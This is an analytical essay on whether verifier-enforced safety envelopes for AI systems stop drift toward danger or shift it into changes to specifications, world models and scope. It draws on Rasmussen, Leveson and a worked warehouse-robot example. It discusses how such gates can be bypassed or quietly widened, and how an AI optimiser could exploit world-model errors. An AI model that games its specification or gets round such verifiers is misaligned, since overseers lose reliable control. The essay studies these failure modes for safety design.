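# Does a formally verified safety limit stop drift toward danger, or move the drift into how the limit is defined?

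## Rasmussen's account of drift and what a verifier would change

Drift toward danger happens when people in an organisation, under pressure to save money or effort, make small changes to how they work. Each change is sensible at the time, but over months or years they add up until an ordinary slip can cause a disaster. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory, gave the idea its best-known form in 1997. Later writers have applied it to hospitals and large software services.

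Guaranteed-safe AI is a more recent proposal from computer science. Its proponents want an AI system to act only after a computer has checked a proof that the action stays within a written safety limit. In Rasmussen's account, organisations drift partly because they cannot see where safe operation ends, and a limit that software checks before every action is hard to overlook. The limit's effect on drift depends on what is drifting and how the limit is set.

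### How work migrates

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, noted that accident investigations often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases, but he thought the figure explained little. People at work practically never follow rules to the letter, because whoever wrote the instruction had one task in mind and the worker has several going at once. Civil servants can disrupt an office without walking out, just by following every rule. So after any accident, an investigator will find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice. Rasmussen proposed describing the limits within which people work and the pressures that act on them there, instead of sorting behaviour into correct acts and errors.

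Rasmussen drew this as a map on which each point is a possible way of doing a job and three boundaries enclose the usable region. Crossing one boundary makes the organisation fail economically, and crossing another makes the workload unacceptable to the people who carry it. People may lose control of the process they are running if they cross the third, which Rasmussen labelled the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. A plainer name for it is the boundary of safe operation, meaning the real limit, whether or not anyone has written it down.

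Inside the region, the goals of the work leave people many choices about how to do it. A ferry crew has to get the ship out on time with its cargo aboard, but that goal does not determine who checks what, in which order or how carefully. People also adjust their methods as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compared this local variation to the Brownian motion of gas molecules, which is constant but has no direction of its own.

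Two gradients give the variation in people's work a direction. As workers try things out, they learn which variants take less effort, and management makes sure they also learn which ones cost less. They keep the variants that save effort or money and drop the rest. The variation then becomes a trend away from two of the three boundaries, economic failure and overload, and toward the third. Rasmussen concluded that a systematic migration toward that boundary is "very likely", and that an accident may follow where a crossing cannot be undone.

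In Rasmussen's account, an organisation can drift toward an accident without anyone being reckless. He cited court reports on the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Chernobyl reactor and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. Others had seen a coincidence of independent failures in these accidents, but Rasmussen interpreted them as the movement of whole organisations toward an accident under competitive pressure. Because courts report on organisations that had accidents, their reports cannot show how many others felt the same pressure and stopped short. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, also pointed out that Rasmussen's diagram does not specify units of movement or measurable boundaries. The account explains well why certain accidents look alike afterwards, but it is poorly suited to telling a particular manager how much room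 is left.

Rasmussen also mapped the boundary of safe operation as people perceive it, which lies inside the actual boundary. The gap between the two is a margin for error. Safety campaigns help to keep that gap open by countering the cost gradient, but in his view this effort never ends, because a campaign works only for as long as people keep it up.

### Why the safety boundary is hard to see

Workers and managers get regular feedback about the other two boundaries. An overspent budget shows up in the accounts, and an overloaded crew feels it by the end of the shift. They get no comparable signal about the boundary of safe operation, mainly because of good engineering.

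Designers of hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, several protective layers arranged so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. A worker who skips one of the checks therefore sees nothing happen. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers and each fails once in a hundred times that it is needed. All three fail together once in a million times. If the crew has stopped maintaining one of them, that rises to once in ten thousand, which is a hundred times worse but still so rare that the crew may work there for years without noticing a difference. They do notice the time they save. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time", and he endorsed the investigators' phrase about an accident that was waiting for its release. If the slip that set off the accident had not happened, another would very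 likely have set it off later.

The layers also make people who never meet depend on each other. Rasmussen analyses the Zeebrügge accident as a tree of decisions made at different times and places. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment that increased its weight, truck companies' routines allowed excess loads, and passenger management let too many people aboard. Elsewhere, operations managers moved the ship to the Zeebrügge route, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision maker was trying to run one part of the business economically, and none could see the whole tree. How far a captain could safely depart from the docking procedure depended on what the truck companies and the shipyard had done. The boundary of safe operation can therefore move closer to an actor who has changed nothing.

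*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), a later article on hospitals, concludes that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the boundary lies. One of its cases shows how little people can learn from a near miss. A surgical team anaesthetised a patient who would need an intensive-care bed after the operation. No bed was free yet, but the team went ahead because starting in the expectation of one had become routine. The patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse and stayed, so the team had to call off the operation with its own patient already anaesthetised. The routine had presumably worked many times before, and each success made it look a little more like proper procedure.

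Cook and Rasmussen's 2005 model added a "marginal boundary", which the 1997 diagram did not have in this form. This is the limit an organisation accepts, some way inside the true one, and the organisation treats any crossing of it as a near miss that calls for immediate correction. The accepted limit can drift, as the work itself can. A widely publicised accident moves it inward suddenly. Over a long quiet period it moves gradually outward, because people who have crossed it a few times without harm come to regard it as needlessly strict.

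### What the verifier would check

Rasmussen recommended making boundaries explicit and visible to the people who work near them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter boundary for AI systems, one that a machine can compute and enforce. They were responding to the limits of testing, not to Rasmussen. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour, but finding none proves little, so they argued that developers of highly capable systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of the kind society already expects for aircraft and nuclear plants.

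Their framework has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that accepts an action, or a whole system, only with a proof that it meets the specification under the world model, or with a proved bound on the probability that it does not.

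One of their examples is screening orders sent to companies that synthesise custom DNA for laboratories. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification requires the company to refuse sequences that could be used to produce pathogens or toxic substances. The system must verify that each order's risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound before the order goes to the synthesiser.

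In the formal version, a policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modeller express uncertainty about the odds. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for ψ(π, *m*) falls within a range that somebody has declared permissible.

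That condition uses the model *m* in place of the world itself, so the guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. If *m* leaves out a way in which the action does harm, the harm can occur even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple estimate of its effect. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a perfect proof will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. They therefore also want the model to cover every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. In addition, they call for monitors that check during operation whether the model still fits, and a trustworthy backup system that can bring things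 to a safe state if it does not.

Comparing this with Rasmussen's map requires three more terms. The *scope* is the set of situations, components and people to which the specification is held to apply. In the DNA case, it determines which machines, customers and kinds of order go through the check. The *envelope* is the set of actions the verifier will accept, which the specification, world model and scope together determine. A *hard constraint* is a limit that those it binds cannot break in operation, because the machinery does not execute non-compliant actions. Dalrymple and colleagues make the envelope a hard constraint by requiring the verifier to approve any output before it reaches the world. A worker can break an ordinary safety rule, by contrast, and explain later or never have to explain.

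The gate constrains the AI system but not the people who write the specification, build the world model and decide the scope. Those people work in organisations with budgets and deadlines.

Most of this is still a plan. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, language models that choose and carry out sequences of actions. They found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. The most mature method, monitoring during operation, covers single steps or short stretches. Writing the specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language and kept the intended meaning in 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. The reviewers give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow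 domains, so the percentages are a rough indication at best.

The political side of the plan has changed as well. In 2024, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international consensus on this had become less likely, and the programme now focuses on tools for producing verified software and control systems quickly. A verifier takes its specifications and assumptions as given, and Ammann added that as proof-finding scales up, what people have to take on trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

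### Two kinds of drift

Speed limits show the difference between a drift in behaviour and a drift in the limit. Traffic engineers in much of the United States have long followed the "85% rule", which sets the limit at the speed of the 15th-fastest vehicle in every hundred on an open road, rounded to the nearest 5 mph. *Today's speed limits grew out of studies on rural roads* (McMurray, 2025) describes an Ohio township that asked for a review of Mitchaw Road, which runs past two schools and a busy park and has a limit of 55 mph. Local officials wanted 40 or lower, but the county's engineers measured the traffic and found that, under the rule, the limit should be 60.

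If drivers on such a road edge up from 55 to 60 while the sign stays the same, that is *operating drift*, a gradual movement of behaviour toward or across a fixed boundary. If the authorities then change the sign to 60 because people drive that fast, that is *definition drift*. In a verified system, definition drift is a gradual change to the specification, the world model or the scope, under pressure for performance, so that the verifier accepts more than before. On Mitchaw Road the authorities did not take that second step. Ohio law sets maximum speeds for each type of road whatever the 85% rule suggests, and the sign still read 55 when McMurray wrote.

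Anyone who looks only at compliance can easily confuse the two. In the 1990s, the FHWA, the US federal highway agency, examined roads whose speed limits had been changed. Violations fell where the limit had been raised, but actual speeds changed by less than 1.5 mph. The agency attributed the fall to "a change in how compliance is measured".

Krasnovsky gives this a formula. His subject is software that repeats a failed request, which rescues some requests but adds load, so operators cap the share of attempts that may be repeats. Write *r* for the measured share, ρ for the cap and *m* for the margin between them (no relation to the world model above). Then *m* = ρ − *r*, and any change in the margin splits into two parts:

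Δ*m* = Δρ − Δ*r*

In one of his test runs, 20 of 120 attempts (16.67%) were repeats. Revising the cap from 50% to 20% cut the margin from 33.33 percentage points to 3.33, although the software's behavior hadn't changed. Raising a limit increases the margin in the same way. If a road's speed limit goes from 55 to 60 mph while traffic stays at 60, the margin rises from −5 mph to zero.

Krasnovsky is careful to say that he has not yet tied his caps to any actual failure of service. That gap matters here, because safety depends on a third quantity. Let *b* be the boundary of safe operation, on the road perhaps the speed above which a driver can no longer stop for a child who runs out of the park. The true margin is then

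*b* − *r* = (*b* − ρ) + (ρ − *r*)

The first bracket is the distance between the written limit and the real one, which no instrument can measure directly. The second is compliance, which anyone with a speed gun can measure. Definition drift shrinks the first bracket, while operating drift shrinks the second and makes it negative once behaviour passes the written limit. A real envelope has many more dimensions than a speed limit, but it has the same two gaps.

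A higher limit is not always a worse one. Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, told McMurray that people drive at the speed that suits the road, whatever the sign says, and that the 85% rule is usually the safest way to keep vehicles at similar speeds. On that view, the old limit was wrong. The evidence on crashes leans against him. The IIHS, a research institute funded by US motor insurers, holds that speeds and fatal crashes both rise after a limit goes up. Its 2019 study, which McMurray cites, estimated an 8.5% increase in the chance of fatalities on interstate highways for every 5 mph added to a state's maximum. Even so, widening an AI system's envelope can be a correction, if someone has learned that the old one was too cautious. The envelope can also widen because the old one was costing money, and the new text may be identical in both cases.

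Suppose the DNA company's verifier rejects harmless orders and customers are leaving. The company could raise the risk bound, which changes the specification. It could adopt a biological model that predicts less harm from the same sequence, or it could exempt long-standing university customers, which narrows the scope. Each change would let the same order through, and the synthesiser would still refuse everything the revised rules required it to refuse.

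If every car had a governor that kept it from exceeding the posted limit, speeding would end and ρ − *r* could never fall below zero. Measurements under the 85% rule could also no longer support raising a limit from 55 to 60, because no one could drive at 60 on a 55 road. Drivers who wanted a higher limit would have to petition for it or go through the legislature. They might give up, or they might petition harder than they did when they could simply speed.

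### The question and three answers

Suppose a verifier enforces an envelope as a hard constraint while the pressure of cost and workload stays as strong as before. Does the movement toward the boundary of safe operation stop, or does it continue through changes to the specification, the world model and the scope until the envelope extends past that boundary? In the notation above, the hard constraint fixes the sign of ρ − *r*. The dispute is about what happens to *b* − ρ, and there are three answers.

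- **The drift ends.** A system that cannot carry out a non-compliant action stays inside its envelope however strong the pressure, so the slow erosion that Rasmussen described has nothing left to work on.
- **The drift moves into the definition.** Pressure that can no longer carry behaviour past the limit falls on the people who set the limit, and they widen the envelope in small steps that each look reasonable.
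- **It depends on who may change the definition.** The same verifier can go with a stable envelope or a creeping one, according to who has the power to amend the specification, world model and scope, on what evidence and by what procedure.

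## The case that a hard constraint ends the drift

Rasmussen's own recommendation supports the view that a formally verified limit stops drift. He compared three ways to keep work away from the boundary of safe operation: widening the margin, campaigning for safety, and finding the boundary and showing it to the people who work near it. He considered the last the most promising.

Rasmussen distrusted wider margins because people tend to use them up. Researchers had found road users doing this with anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. He thought people judge how close they are to losing control, so when a device lets them go further before that happens, they go further. If the new design also leaves less room to recover from a mistake, the system can become more dangerous. An explicit boundary may also save money, because an organisation that knows where the boundary is can work close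 to it. Rasmussen thought this might be safer than demanding large margins that wear away unpredictably under pressure.

When Rasmussen wrote, nuclear and chemical plants came closest to having such a boundary. Analysts predicted how accidents could unfold and calculated the overall risk. Once that risk was accepted, their model and its assumptions became the conditions for running the plant. But Rasmussen thought that most recent major accidents in large industrial systems came from running them outside the predicted conditions, during critical periods of strong competitive pressure. If he was right, writing down an explicit boundary was not enough, because operators could still cross it.

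A verifier would prevent that, but Rasmussen's remedy also included having people learn to cope at the boundary. A system that blocks the last step gives them no practice at recovering from it.

### Preventing migration by design

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, turned Rasmussen's diagnosis into a design principle. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) argued that migration toward higher risk "is predictable and can be prevented by appropriate system design". Following Rasmussen, she reasoned that engineers can use the gradients of cost and effort to predict which way people will move. People can keep adapting safely as long as they stay inside the safety constraints, but danger arises when they explore the edge and nothing enforces it.

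*Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), an essay that discusses Leveson's work, quotes an example of such a constraint: the power must never be on when the access door is open. An electrician in a hurry can ignore a warning sign on the door. If opening the door cuts the current, the electrician can still change the order, tools and timing of the job, but cannot work with the door open and the power on.

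The chemical plant at Bhopal had many rules that, like warning signs, relied on people to obey them. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes a plant that was losing money and had orders to cut costs. The operating manual told staff never to fill the tanks of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, more than halfway and to keep a refrigeration unit running. Staff broke both rules. An audit two years before the disaster had recorded most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide, the owner, did not make sure they were corrected. A valve that closed automatically when a tank was half full would have enforced at least the first rule without anyone having to act on the audit.

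Leveson therefore prioritises preventing migration over detecting it. Detection is especially hard in software because, as Krasnovsky points out, engineers change a system's architecture so often that a monitor can become outdated before the rare event it should warn about. Common anomaly-detection methods can also confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk, whereas a gate that checks each action does not have to recognise a trend.

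The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on each other, because each extra safety device adds complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core, which partly melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the example but reply that Perrow considered only redundancy, which means adding backup layers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate the parts or fit an interlock like the one on the electrician's door. Dulac and colleagues also doubt that good intentions can replace such measures. They write that when safety conflicts with other goals, it will not always come first "unless there are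 safeguards to require this".

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the automation contrary to the manufacturer's guidance. Dobbe suggests, as one remedy, restricting the vision system to situations in which its errors cannot cause a hazard, so that the car would enforce a limit previously left to the manual. He also considers it dangerous to rely on an AI system's internal model to hold all the safety constraints, which is a reason to use a separate verifier. However, he holds that no technical constraint is enough without institutions that watch how people use the system.

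### What drift needs

Drift depends on several conditions, and a verifier removes some better than others. One condition is that people cannot see the safety boundary. When a verifier rejects an action, it gives them some of the feedback they lack before any harm occurs. The rejection shows where the written limit is, so its value as feedback depends on how closely that limit matches the real boundary.

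Drift also depends on small violations that have no consequences. According to *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, such lapses can become normal practice in hospitals even when staff report them. A hard constraint prevents these violations in every action that passes through it, so nobody can get used to them.

A third condition is that people take past success as proof of safety. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, a paper on aviation safety, observes that after a safe landing, a decision that saved time looks safe, although chance may have determined the result. A verifier does not use the track record, so the ten-thousandth request has to pass the same test as the first. But the managers who review the envelope may still conclude from a decade without incidents that it is too strict.

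A verifier is least effective against delayed harm. An airline that greases a part less often saves money immediately, but the part wears out over years. The verifier can reject the new schedule in advance only if the world model extends far enough into the future to include the damage. If the model covers one month and the part fails after three years, every monthly plan may pass.

### The induction argument

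The strongest support for the view that a verified safety limit stops drift is a mathematical argument. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write formal safety specifications for drones and robots to guarantee that a controller keeps the machine in a safe region.

Let *x* be the state of the system and its surroundings, and let *S* be the set of states that the specification allows. For an action *a* in state *x*, let *F*(*x*, *a*) be the set of all states that could follow according to the world model. The verifier accepts *a* only with a proof that

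*F*(*x*, *a*) ⊆ *S*

In words, every possible next state must also lie in *S*. If the system starts in *S*, the first accepted action leaves it in *S*, so the second action also starts in *S* and leaves the system there. By induction, no sequence of accepted actions, however long, can take the system out of *S*. Control engineers call such a set an *invariant set*.

Suppose a vehicle must stop before a closed barrier. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of *v* metres per second it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop. *S* contains every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. The vehicle is 50 metres from the barrier and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The driver asks to hold that speed for half a second, and the verifier accepts because this would leave 40 metres. The driver then asks for another half second.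 That would leave only 30 metres, so the verifier refuses and now accepts only full braking.

A driver who is running late reaches the limit sooner but cannot pass it. Rasmussen's gradients of cost and effort influence which actions people propose, but the proof holds whatever they propose. It therefore covers a driver who tests the limit all day as well as a cautious one.

The proof requires certainty at each step. If the verifier proves only that each action is very probably safe, the guarantee weakens as actions accumulate, just as it does with a small chance of model error at each step. To avoid this, the specification has to limit the total risk over the whole operating period.

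### Why approval step by step is weaker

Many organisations approve changes by comparing them with current practice. Suppose a reviewer accepts any change that adds no more than a small amount δ to the risk. After *n* changes the risk may have risen by *n*δ, which has no upper limit as *n* grows. The verifier instead compares each new state with *S*, so previous approvals don't affect its decision.

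Dekker gives the example of a screw and nut in the tail of Alaska Airlines' MD-80 aircraft, which needed regular greasing. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the assembly on this family of aircraft every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the airline's interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. No extension after 1985 added more than about 60%, yet the final interval was more than seven times the upper end of the manufacturer's original recommendation. Dekker writes that each departure from the norm that went well became the basis for the next. In 2000 the assembly failed in flight on one of the aircraft, which crashed into the Pacific.

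A fixed cap of 1,000 hours on the greasing interval would have blocked the 1991 extension and both later ones. But the interval was itself a written limit, so extending it was definition drift. The cap would have helped only if the people who extended the interval had been unable to raise the cap too.

### What the proof assumes

The induction argument has seven premises:

- The system starts in *S*.
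- Every state in *S* is in fact safe, so that *S* lies inside the boundary of safe operation.
- The world model is correct. Whatever state actually follows an action is one that the model treated as possible, and the sensors report the current state accurately.
- The verifier never accepts an action without a valid proof.
- There is no route around the verifier. Anything that could move the system out of *S* either has to pass the check or appears in the world model as a possible disturbance.
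- Every state in *S* has at least one acceptable action, and the system can carry it out in time.
- The envelope is fixed. The specification, world model and scope stay the same from the first step to the last.

The premise that the proofs are valid is the one software developers can come closest to guaranteeing. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. People need to trust that short program, but they do not have to understand the AI system or the proof.

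The premise about available actions explains why *S* must exclude some states in which nothing bad has happened yet. When the vehicle is 30 metres from the barrier and moving at 20 metres per second, it is undamaged but can no longer avoid a crash. The backup system that Dalrymple and colleagues call for would help keep a safe action available. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited period. If it failed verification then, it would shut down or switch to a safe mode.

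Resilience engineers, who study how people keep complex systems working, doubt that designers can list the acceptable actions in advance. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) explains that many of them think every design is incomplete and that operators' improvisations usually make the system safer. Investigators tend to notice only the improvisations that precede an accident. Leveson disagrees, arguing that engineers who depend on human adaptation have not controlled the hazards properly. *Safe by design* finds merit in both positions. If the resilience engineers are right, a hard constraint will sometimes block the one improvised action that would have prevented an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this with the example of a self-driving car that keeps to a smaller core specification when it meets a situation its designers did not model. A smaller specification blocks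 fewer improvisations, but someone still has to choose the core rules in advance.

Hardware attacks and organisational decisions can both bypass a verifier. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware underneath, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want components that detect tampering. In the Zeebrügge ferry case, truck companies and a shipyard had changed how much weight the ship carried, and a verifier that checked only the captain's commands would not have covered their decisions. People whose actions the verifier doesn't check may also relax their own precautions because they trust it, as the drivers Rasmussen describes did when they had better brakes.

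Leveson's own work gives a strong reason to doubt that every state in *S* is safe. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that mattered for safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system, rather than from failures to implement the written requirements. Leveson concludes that making software match its requirements does little for safety. The study covered only two spacecraft, but its finding applies directly to a verifier, whose proofs take the specification as given.

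The three answers differ most directly on the premise that the envelope stays fixed. When staff at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration unit, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it could no longer give early warning that the tanks were heating up. An automatic shutdown set to the same threshold would have had the same weakness. The induction argument assumes that nobody can make such a change, but gives no reason to expect that assumption to hold.

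### A specification that leaves nothing to gain

The verifier holds even if an AI system constantly tests its limits, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want to give the system less reason to do so. They argue that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

Suppose the DNA company rewarded its AI system for making the estimated risk of each order as low as possible. The system would tend to choose sequences whose risk the biological model underestimates, since these get the best scores. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people or machines optimise for it. If the specification instead only requires the risk to be below one in a million, an order at one in two million passes just as well as an order at one in a billion, so the system gains nothing by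 lowering the estimate further once it has met the requirement.

For the same reason, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications that score the state of the world on an unlimited scale. An upper limit is necessary but not sufficient, because a score can keep rising without ever reaching its limit. For example, a score of 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* measures effort, always stays below 1, so more effort always raises the score a little. The specification also needs a level that the system can reach and that counts as complete.

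This answers the worry that an AI system will distort its behaviour to look ever safer, but it does not remove the pressure from the performance goal. The DNA company earns money from every order it fills, and it would earn more if it could also fill the orders just above the risk limit. Economists call the gain from relaxing such a limit by one unit its shadow price, and it can be large even when every order the company fills is compliant.

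Defenders of the hard constraint can reply that pressure causes drift only if it can change what happens. In Rasmussen's account, it does so through workers' many small departures from the rules, which nobody decides on and few people notice. The DNA company's sales staff cannot fill a rejected order this way, however much they want to, because the synthesiser will not make it. They can look for other customers or pay for a more precise screening method that clears more harmless orders within the same limit. Otherwise they have to ask someone to change the envelope, which is a deliberate and visible act. Dalrymple and colleagues count this visibility as a major benefit, because regulators and the public can examine a concrete specification and challenge its assumptions.

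They also expect the cost of compliance to fall. A company that relies on testing has to pay for new tests for every AI system. Once a company has a good specification and an efficient way to verify systems against it, each further system should cost much less to check, which weakens the incentive to cut corners. The company would still lose the revenue from orders it has to refuse.

The reply is convincing about operating drift but weaker about changes to the envelope, because a visible change can still be bad. Alaska Airlines also had to check its aircraft for wear in the screw assembly. Between 1985 and 1996 it extended the interval between those checks in several steps, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. According to Dekker, the airline broke no rules and the regulator agreed to the changes.

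## The case that the pressure moves into the definition

A hard constraint stops people from acting on the pressure of cost and workload, but it leaves the pressure in place. Alaska Airlines saved money each time it lengthened the interval between greasings of the screw, and it would have wanted the savings just as much if a machine had enforced the interval. People who expect definition drift think that those under such pressure will try to change how the limit is defined. Their argument starts from a standard result in mathematical optimisation.

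### The price of a binding limit

Let *x* now stand for a choice about how to run a system, *f*(*x*) for the performance it brings, and *g*(*x*) for the quantity that the specification limits. As before, ρ is the written limit. The operator wants to

maximise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ ρ

If the choice with the highest performance already satisfies the limit, the limit costs the operator nothing. Otherwise the operator goes right up to it, so that *g*(*x*) = ρ, and the constraint *binds*. Write *x*(ρ) for the best choice under a given limit and *V*(ρ) for the performance it brings. At that choice *f*′(*x*) = λ*g*′(*x*), where the number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the operator raises ρ slightly, performance rises at the rate

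*V*′(ρ) = *f*′(*x*)·*x*′(ρ) = λ·*g*′(*x*)·*x*′(ρ) = λ

The last step works because *g*(*x*) stays equal to ρ, so *g*′(*x*)·*x*′(ρ) equals 1. The multiplier is therefore the shadow price of the limit. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, a page of teaching notes for economists, derives the same result for two variables.

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns 60*v* − 5*v*² dollars an hour at a speed of *v* metres per second. Faster trips bring in more money, but the cost of wear and damaged goods grows with the square of the speed. With no limit, the best speed is 6 metres per second, which earns $180 an hour.

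The safety specification requires the robot to be able to stop within 3 metres whenever a person may be in its path. The warehouse applies this to every hour in which anyone is on the floor, which means every working hour. The world model assumes that the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance in metres is

*g*(*v*) = 0.5*v* + *v*²/4

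At 6 metres per second the robot would need 12 metres. The highest speed at which it can stop within 3 metres is 2.61 metres per second, and at that speed it earns $122 an hour. The shadow price is the ratio of the two slopes:

λ = (60 − 10*v*)/(0.5 + 0.5*v*) ≈ 33.9/1.80 ≈ $19 an hour per metre

The robot fully satisfies its specification and would gain nothing by stopping in 2 metres. The specification therefore puts no pressure on it, as Dalrymple and colleagues intended, and the $19 comes from the earnings.

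An extra metre is also worth more when the limit is stricter, so users have the most reason to try to loosen the most cautious specification. Under a limit of 2 metres, the robot would earn $100 an hour, and an extra metre would be worth about $27. That value would fall to about $11 under a limit of 5 metres and reach zero only at 12 metres, where the limit no longer changes anything.

### Four ways to the same gain

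The operator cannot run the robot at 2.7 metres per second, because the verifier will reject that speed. But the limit of 2.61 depends on a number in the specification, two numbers in the world model, the definition of a person in the path, and a decision about where the rule applies. Changing any of these can raise the robot's earnings.

**Loosening the limit.** If the warehouse allows 3.5 metres instead of 3, the verified speed rises to 2.87 metres per second and earnings rise to $131. The gain of just under $9 is slightly less than half the shadow price, because the shadow price falls as the limit loosens. This is the most visible of the four changes, since anyone who compares the old and new specifications can see the extra half metre.

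If an engineer raises the assumed braking from 2 to 2.5 metres per second squared, the verifier now accepts a speed of 2.82 metres per second, and the robot earns $129. The specification still requires the robot to stop within 3 metres, and the proof is still valid. But if the brakes themselves haven't changed, the robot needs 3.40 metres to stop.

Published proofs of this kind make such a revision easy. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a computer theorem prover to show that a broad class of controllers avoids collisions. For a robot that does not accelerate while it reacts, their stopping distance is the formula above. They left braking power and reaction time as symbols, so the theorems hold for every value, and somebody who changes the assumed braking only has to enter a different number, without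 proving anything again. Mitsch and colleagues point out that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic.

If the warehouse has fitted better brakes, the new number is accurate and the revision is a correction. A monitor that measured deceleration during operation could show whether the number is right after one hard stop, so braking is one of the easier assumptions to check, while assumptions about people are harder.

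Mitsch and colleagues' work is an example of how the need for performance can shape such an assumption. They wanted to prove that a robot can cross an intersection as well as avoid collisions there. No robot can cross if something blocks the way forever, so they assumed that anything crossing its path keeps moving at or above some minimum speed. Their controller uses that speed to decide when the robot may pass behind a moving obstacle. The assumption is explicit, and a proof that the robot can cross needs something like it, but the model doesn't cover a person who stops halfway across.

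**Reinterpreting a term.** Somebody can also change what "a person in its path" covers without changing any word or number in the specification. The warehouse might count only people whom the cameras detect in the robot's own aisle, instead of everyone on the floor. If this frees the robot from the limit for one working hour in ten, it can run at 6 metres per second in that hour, and its average earnings rise to $128.

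Even specialists who define safety in logic have several definitions to choose from. Mitsch and colleagues use "passive safety" to mean that a robot never collides with anything while it is moving, though it may stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision. A third version makes the robot responsible only for certain directions, such as its front and sides, so whoever hits it from behind is to blame. There are proofs for all three versions, so a warehouse could switch from passive friendly safety to the weaker passive safety and still advertise its robot as formally verified.

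Terms like "person" or "harm" are harder to define in formal logic than a distance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, and that a specification can use a neural network to decide whether such a term applies. Retraining that network changes the specification, even though its text stays the same. For example, an engineer might retrain a person detector because it keeps mistaking coats on hooks for people. If the new version also stops detecting somebody crouching behind a pallet, the envelope has widened although nobody decided to widen it.

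**Narrowing the scope.** Finally, the warehouse can exempt one aisle from the specification because staff rarely go there. If the robot spends a fifth of its working time in that aisle, running at 6 metres per second, it earns $134 an hour on average.

| Change | Speed the robot may run at | Earnings per hour | Actual stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.61 m/s | $122 | 3.00 m |
| Limit loosened to 3.5 m | 2.87 m/s | $131 | 3.50 m |
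| Assumed braking raised to 2.5 m/s² | 2.82 m/s | $129 | 3.40 m with the old brakes |
| Fewer people count as "in the path" | 6 m/s for one hour in ten | $128 on average | 12 m in those hours |
| One aisle out of scope | 6 m/s for one hour in five | $134 on average | 12 m in that aisle |

Narrowing the scope brings in the most money and leaves the 3-metre rule unchanged, so an auditor who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong. The changes can also add up. With a limit of 3.5 metres and an assumed braking of 2.5, the verifier would accept a speed of 3.12 metres per second. On the old brakes, the robot would need 3.99 metres to stop from that speed, a third more than at the start, although neither change alone would add more than half a metre.

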